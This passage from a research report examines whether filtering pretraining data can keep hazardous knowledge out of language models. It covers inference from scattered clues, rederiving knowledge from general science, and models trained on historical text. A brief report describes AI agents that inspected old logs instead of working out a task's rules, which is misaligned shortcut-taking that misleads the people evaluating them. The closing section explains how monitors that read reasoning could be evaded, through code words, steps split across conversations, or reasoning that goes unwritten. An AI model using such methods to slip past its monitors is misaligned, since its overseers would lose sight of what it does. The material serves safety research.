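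Models may have succeeded on cities and failed in these cases because only the city facts lower the training loss. Placing City 50337 in Paris makes thousands of training documents easier to predict, so training pushes the model towards that conclusion. Knowing that Russ's spouse was born in Showing does not help predict any document, because no document mentions the two together. If so, a model is most likely to infer a hidden fact during training when the fact helps explain a lot of permitted text. A general principle of chemistry would meet this condition, but the result of combining two obscure facts usually would not.

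### Larger and newer models

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence on all four tasks given to both models. On three of them, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 did, so its advantage was in drawing the conclusion. But both models are closed and may differ in much more than size, and both are now several generations old.

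There is less evidence that larger models are better at combining separate facts. Karmim and colleagues found no improvement between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and they cite earlier work in which the problem persisted up to 175 billion. Balesni and colleagues tested larger models on questions about real people and places, and saw hints that the gap between answering directly and answering in written steps was narrowing. However, the training corpus may already contain the combined answers to questions about real facts. Research that Balesni and colleagues cite attributes much, but not all, of the models' success to memorizing such answers.

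Results in mathematics are similarly mixed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026) examined how often models reach the answer internally before they write it down. On simple problems, models with 32 billion parameters did this more often than models with 7 billion, but on competition problems it was largely undetectable. Solving a maths problem doesn't require recalling rare facts, so the result may not carry over to tasks that do.

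A change in a model's design could matter more than its size. Zhang and colleagues built a looped version of their model, which passes information through the same layers twice. The model can look up anything on the second pass that it can look up on the first, and this version answered all the types of two-step question that the ordinary one had failed. A developer might adopt such a design for reasons unrelated to safety, and a filter tested on ordinary models could then protect less than expected.

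None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026, which usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so largely removes the difficulty of combining two facts they have already learned.

### Behaviour learned from harmless examples

Models can infer how to behave as well as what is true. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes research in which models trained to show a behaviour could then describe it, although no training document described it. Related work by Betley and colleagues in 2025 is about how far a learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites two of their papers among the evidence that narrow fine-tuning can produce broad and unexpected behaviour. It also mentions a case where a quirk a developer trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model, and research showing that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken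 safety training.

A speaker at an MIT seminar (2026) used Betley and colleagues' work to illustrate that what a dataset teaches may not be visible in its individual examples. The speaker noted that researchers often check a dataset by showing a few examples to a language model, which would miss anything that emerges only from the whole dataset.

Larger models do not seem especially prone to carrying a trained behaviour over to other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models showed a behaviour on the subject they had trained on and on other subjects. For any given pair of subjects, the relationship between the two was nearly the same across model families and sizes, so a larger model that learned the behaviour equally well would show it about as strongly on other subjects as a smaller one.

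This is only indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge, because a general manner of behaving requires less precise detail than a technical fact.

### Why complete removal is no guarantee

A model may still know about a subject even if its weights contain no information from any document about it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show why in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using mutual information. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reveals about B, and it is zero when A and B are independent.

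Suppose someone draws a set of harmful documents, D_H, and separately draws a set of safe ones. A perfect filter removes every harmful document, and the developer trains a model with weights Θ on the rest. The weights depend only on the safe documents and on random choices made during training, neither of which has any connection to D_H. Therefore

I(D_H; Θ) = 0.

The safe documents may teach a model enough to do what the harmful ones describe, just as students who have studied a subject can pass an exam without having seen the questions. This is possible even though nobody could learn anything from the weights about which harmful documents were in the set, because those documents are only one sample of what people might write about the subject.

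The same gap affects fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues construct a toy model whose input x is either 1 or −1 and whose correct answer is x. The model outputs a·x, and its developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and gives no information about the correct answer. Its loss on any example is ½(a − 1)². A single step of fine-tuning, with a step size of 1, moves a from 0 to 1 and makes the model correct on every input. One step is enough because the input already contains the answer. A filtered model that has learned the neighbouring science could similarly have little left to learn.

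They also report that, in short fine-tuning tests on O'Brien and colleagues' models, rescaling some of the weights without changing the models' outputs could erase or reverse the apparent advantage of filtering.

The argument shows that a model could still have a capability, or quickly regain it, even after perfect removal, but not that either happens in any real case. Whether the permitted biology in an actual corpus supports a particular dangerous task depends on the task and the model, and cannot be determined from mutual information. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attacker down, but argue that a guarantee would also need assumptions about how fine-tuning changes the model.

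Assuming that the two sets are drawn independently also makes the filter look better than it could be in practice. Scientists cite, summarize and respond to one another's papers, so the permitted documents in a real corpus contain some information about the removed ones. The mutual information would then be above zero even if the filter caught every document it should.

### Judging documents one at a time

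Filters evaluate each document separately. If a developer wanted to hide the identity of City 50337, a single document giving its distance from Sydney would not count as unwanted. Even a filter that removed every document stating the city's name would have left GPT-3.5's training text unchanged.

Removing the clues as well is hard. If a developer filtered out 99% of the 5,045 documents giving distances for each city, about 50 would remain, and about three distances are enough to locate a city geometrically. We don't know whether the model could do it with 50, because the researchers did not look for the smallest number that works. A more sample-efficient model would presumably need fewer, so learning from fewer examples and inferring unstated facts may reinforce each other in defeating a filter.

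A developer also cannot feasibly check documents in combination, because a corpus of 300 million documents contains about 45 quadrillion pairs, and an inference may depend on hundreds of documents at once. The influence functions that Chen and colleagues proposed, which trace an ability back to training documents, would avoid this search. They would be most useful if the ability came mainly from a few documents. If thousands of documents each contributed a little, as the distances did, removing a few would have little effect, and the developer would have to remove the whole topic.

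The experiments on two-step questions are more encouraging for ordinary filters. Models answering without writing out their reasoning failed to combine invented facts from separate documents, but Balesni and colleagues found that Llama could sometimes combine them when both facts appeared in the same training document. Filters are also most likely to recognize documents that bring together the pieces of a dangerous method. The threshold for filtering out review articles and textbooks should therefore be lower than for papers reporting a single result.

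For facts that a model might infer from many sources, testing the finished model on the most important ones is more informative than measuring the filter's recall. However, a correct answer would not show whether the model inferred the fact or learned it from a document the filter missed.

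## Rederiving excluded knowledge from general science

A model can also work out missing knowledge after training, by reasoning in writing when a user asks for it. This mostly avoids the trouble models have combining facts stored in their weights without writing out the steps. Sceptics of filtering usually have this route in mind when they say that a clever enough model could rebuild whatever a developer removes.

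### The argument that filtering must eventually fail

The people who invented each technology that a filter might target had no text describing it and knew less science than today's ordinary textbooks contain. A model that reasons as well as they did, and has more science to draw on, should be able to repeat their work. A developer could prevent this only by removing general physics, chemistry and biology from the training data or by weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for most users.

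The model would have an advantage over the original discoverers, who did not know whether their goal was possible and spent years on ideas that failed. Someone who asks a model to rederive a known technology knows that it exists and roughly what it does, so they can describe the result they want without using the terms that a filter removed.

The argument is most convincing for knowledge that follows from a few general laws. Suppose a developer wanted to hide the height of a geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. A model that had never seen the figure could still calculate it. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T around the Earth, whose mass is M, gravity provides the acceleration that keeps the satellite on its circle:

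GM/r² = 4π²r/T², so r = (GMT²/4π²)^(1/3).

Here G is the gravitational constant. With T equal to one rotation of the Earth (86,164 seconds), r is about 42,200 km from the Earth's center, or 35,800 km above the ground. A model that had learned the physics of gravity could calculate this height even if a filter had removed every mention of it, so the developer would have to remove that physics from the training data too.

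### What reasoning cannot supply

No short formula gives the melting point of a particular compound, because it depends on how the molecules pack together in a crystal, which is hard to predict from their structure. A chemist can make a rough guess from similar compounds, but needs a measurement or a document that reports one to know the exact value.

Suppose a melting point could be any of 256 whole-degree values, so specifying it takes 8 bits. If a model can narrow these to 32 by reasoning, the reasoning has supplied 3 bits, and the other 5 must come from another source.

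These gaps compound when a procedure depends on many values. With ten values, each narrowed to 32 possibilities, there are 32^10 combinations, or about 10^15. Nobody could try them all if the only feedback were whether the whole procedure worked. But if an experimenter can test each value separately and see whether the guess was too high or too low, 50 tests are enough, five per value. Real procedures usually tolerate some error, which reduces both numbers.

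Practical skill is even harder to derive, because much of it was never written down. A glassblower uses the look and movement of the glass to judge when to turn it and when to stop. A model could correctly explain the physics of cooling glass without enabling a beginner to make a vase.

| Knowledge | Harmless example | Can a good reasoner derive it? | What filtering can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
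| Principles and broad designs | The height of a geostationary orbit | Often, from permitted science | Little against a strong model |
| Measured values and arbitrary particulars | The melting point of a compound | Roughly or not at all | Most, if few documents leak |
| Practical skill | Blowing glass | Only in part | Little, because the text held only part of it |

Most technologies draw on all of these. A filter may therefore fail to hide how something works in principle but still withhold the details needed to make it work. This suggests that developers should worry most about leaked documents that report measurements and operating conditions. General explanations are less worth hiding from a strong model, which could probably produce them anyway.

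### Why discovery needed experiments

The usual reply to the rederivation argument is that reasoning was only part of the original work. The discoverers also ran experiments, most of which failed, and learned from the failures which of many plausible ideas were wrong. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist, makes this point about physics. A theory can be mathematically consistent and still describe a universe that isn't ours. Physicists already have several consistent frameworks for quantum gravity but lack the evidence to choose among them.

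Relativity had experiments behind it, though it is often cited as an example of pure thought. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the expected signs of the Earth moving through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Many physicists continued to believe in the ether and supposed that something hid its effects, until Einstein offered an alternative.

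This reply is limited, because a model does not have to repeat an experiment if a permitted document reports the result. Someone rederiving relativity today, for example, could read about Michelson and Morley's experiment. The reply holds only for results that the filter removed and that no neighbouring field has measured for its own purposes. There may be few such results in a subject closely tied to ordinary medicine or industry.

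Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a different reason for doubting that models can make discoveries. He argues that they are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction (coming up with a new explanation). His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when there were few observations to suggest it. But according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

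A model that can't start a scientific revolution might still be able to rederive an existing technology that was filtered out of its training data. The basic ideas behind such a technology are usually public, and a user can put them in the prompt. The model then mainly has to deduce the rest and fill in details.

A model that goes beyond its training text will also produce falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework for studying why models make things up. That framework treats all statements missing from the training data as equally likely to be true, so it cannot distinguish a discovery from a mistake. The paper adds a set of possible truths that a model might reach. In tests, models from two families made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A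 narrow filter would hardly change that share, so it probably wouldn't make a model less likely to go beyond its data.

A model's errors give less protection when someone can detect them easily. A model can test its own software within seconds. Laboratory work is slower, but AI systems have begun to do some of it. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale University in which Claude chooses the shapes of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the data. One night of this can replace a week of human work. Such automation requires equipment that a computer fully controls, which most laboratories don't have, so for now the need for experiments remains an obstacle in most fields.

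### Telling derivation from recall

Testing whether a model can rederive a discovery is difficult because most models were trained on text about the discoveries that researchers would want to use. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how misleading such tests can be. An open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, meaning a new reading of what scientists already knew. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and the researchers constructed the other two.

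With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the figures on how well each account fitted the data, it was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The exception was relativity, where the model scored 100% in every version because it could recognize the formula from its algebra. The model was small by the standards of 2026 and the test was short, so a stronger model might do better. But a model's ability to explain a famous discovery is poor evidence that the model could have made the discovery itself.

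*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to pretend it knows nothing after a certain date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. This amounts to filtering pretraining data by date, with everything after the cutoff as the forget domain.

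### Models that stop at a date

According to daily.dev, researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, on 80 billion tokens of historical text. Its versions have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In April 2026, talkie was the largest such model its developers knew of.

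The researchers behind talkie suggest testing whether models trained only on older text can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 account of computing machines or the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They gave no results for any of these tests when they introduced talkie.

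The closest available evidence is a programming test. Levine and colleagues gave a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, to models trained on pre-1931 text and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and Talkie, an old-text model, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

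This fits the division between principles and particulars. The rules of Python are arbitrary, and the model could use them only because the prompt supplied examples. The idea of undoing a shift by reversing it is general, and the model could have learned it from older mathematics or books on ciphers. But reversing a shift is a very small step compared with working out a technology.

Levine and colleagues also measured talkie's error in predicting the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The error rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In principle, a model that could foresee later developments would predict descriptions of them with less error. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which studies a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found that the error rose in models of older text whether or not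 their corpus ended at that date, and even in a model whose training text included the work used for the test. Prediction error is therefore weak evidence of what a model can foresee.

Leakage also complicates these tests. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932. The 13-billion-parameter version had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can add later facts to a corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leakage that asks models about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. This inference is sensible for an election, but a correct answer about a scientific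 discovery could come from a leak or from good reasoning.

Models may also look for leaked information instead of reasoning. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tested whether AI agents could discover the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs where the agents could access old logs, they sometimes inspected earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

If talkie failed to rederive later knowledge in a well-controlled test, that would still be weak evidence that filtering works on stronger models. Training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, assuming six per parameter per token, and the largest current pretraining runs use around 25,000 times as much, judging by a figure from Mohri and colleagues. The old text also contains the mistakes of its time. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking a brilliant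 AI in ancient Greece how to land on the moon and hearing that the moon is a god. A modern model's filtered data omits one narrow subject but includes correct science on related subjects, which should make rederivation much easier.

The versions of Ranke-4B are trained on text up to different years, and stronger models built the same way could test which kinds of knowledge filtering keeps out. Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930. A sufficiently good reasoner trained on text up to 1929 could in principle prove the theorems, since they need no new data, but it could not learn Pluto's orbit without photographs of the sky. A model trained on text up to 1933 could have read about both. If better models with the 1929 cutoff began to reach results like Gödel's but not facts like Pluto's orbit, that would confirm that filtering keeps out particular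 facts for longer than general principles.

### What the strongest systems produced in 2026

Systems with far more compute have now produced results that experts had not. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its proof shows it can, and that the question had been open for about 90 years. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

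International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier-Stokes problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.3 million. When the result was announced, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

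There was also a dispute over credit. OpenAI said it had started work after hearing rumours that two researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had resolved a related problem. Their work was on a different set of equations, and OpenAI acknowledged their priority on it. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that mathematicians had exchanged rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations.

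If OpenAI's account is right, the agents derived a proof that no training document contained, and the rumour only prompted the company to try. That would support the rederivation argument, including its claim that it helps to know something may be possible. If the agents had instead built on other people's unpublished ideas, the result would be weaker evidence of what a model can derive from general knowledge.

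Credit for other results is less disputed. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had gone unsolved for 56 years. These systems also used Lean. Mathematical proof is the best case for rederivation because it needs no measurements and a computer can easily reject every wrong attempt. No such check exists for a proposed laboratory procedure.

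In physics, models do very well when a problem has a definite answer. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and exposed small errors in some of the experts' solutions. Because the problems were unpublished, the model was probably not recalling the answers. The News International reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. John Sous, one of the researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can carry out a whole research project.

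The evidence is weaker where nobody can check the answer quickly. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that he had written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The work used about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI provided the computing power. IO+ reports that one physicist pointed to problems introduced by the AI and that another critic, Peter Woit, called the paper a "publicity stunt". It is unclear how much of the work the model did. Even if it did everything, Science 2.0 would count the result only as a candidate theory until it made a prediction that an experiment could confirm. Sky News Arabia describes a similar but smaller case, in which two models drafted a physics paper within hours and people then spent weeks checking it.

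Together, these results suggest that a strong model can derive things it has not read. Developers should assume that a frontier model that knows the neighbouring science well can reconstruct principles and calculations in a filtered subject. None of the results shows a model recovering measured values or working conditions missing from its training data.

### Practical skill

The main evidence on practical skill comes from people using models in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use language models. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and those with models were not significantly more likely to do so. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

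Written tests had suggested otherwise. In Anthropic's trial, for example, access to Claude Opus 4 greatly improved participants' plans. Writing a good plan does not require manual skill or the experience to notice that something has gone wrong. If models help much more with plans than with laboratory work, removing the relevant knowledge from their weights would also affect laboratory work less than plans. The difficulty of the work itself was the main protection against misuse in the laboratory trial, with or without a filter.

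The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. A newer model might guide a novice better, for instance by diagnosing a failed step from a photograph. The trial also tested only beginners, and someone with laboratory skills may lack exactly the knowledge that a filter removes. The trial therefore supports the claim that skill is a separate obstacle, but it cannot show how long that obstacle will last.

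### Visible reasoning as a safeguard

Rathi and Radford's point that filtered models have to reason at length applies directly to rederivation. The model writes out this reasoning in its chain of thought before it answers, and Rathi and Radford expect classifiers that can read the chain of thought to be substantially harder to fool with a jailbreak.

A simple calculation shows why more text could help. Suppose a classifier has a 2% chance of recognizing a dangerous request from any one passage. If the model answers in a single passage, the classifier will almost always miss it. If the model needs 200 passages of reasoning and the chances are independent, the probability that the classifier catches at least one is

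1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

False alarms add up in the same way. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand would flag about 18% of harmless conversations of the same length. The chances are also not really independent, because a user who persuades the model to write in code words could hide every passage at once.

Rederivation is also harder to monitor than Rathi and Radford suggest, because most of the steps are ordinary science. In the geostationary example, a monitor would see Newton's law of gravity, some algebra and the length of a day, none of which is suspicious until the last line. A user could also ask for each step in a separate conversation and combine the answers. The monitor would need to identify where a derivation is heading. A monitor without the excluded knowledge might not detect that another model had reconstructed it, so the developer would probably have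 to keep an unfiltered model for monitoring.

The safeguard also depends on models continuing to write out reasoning that a monitor can follow. OpenAI reported in 2026 that such reasoning had become harder to monitor. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, or writes in a compressed style that no longer reflects how it reached the answer, the developer loses the additional evidence from the written reasoning just as rederivation becomes easier. A classifier that reads the final answer would still work.

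None of this helps with open-weight models, because no developer is monitoring them. The remaining protection against rederivation is the cost of the reasoning and of the experiments needed to check it. Reasoning will likely get cheaper as computing does. Experiments will probably get cheaper more slowly, starting in fields where a machine can run them.
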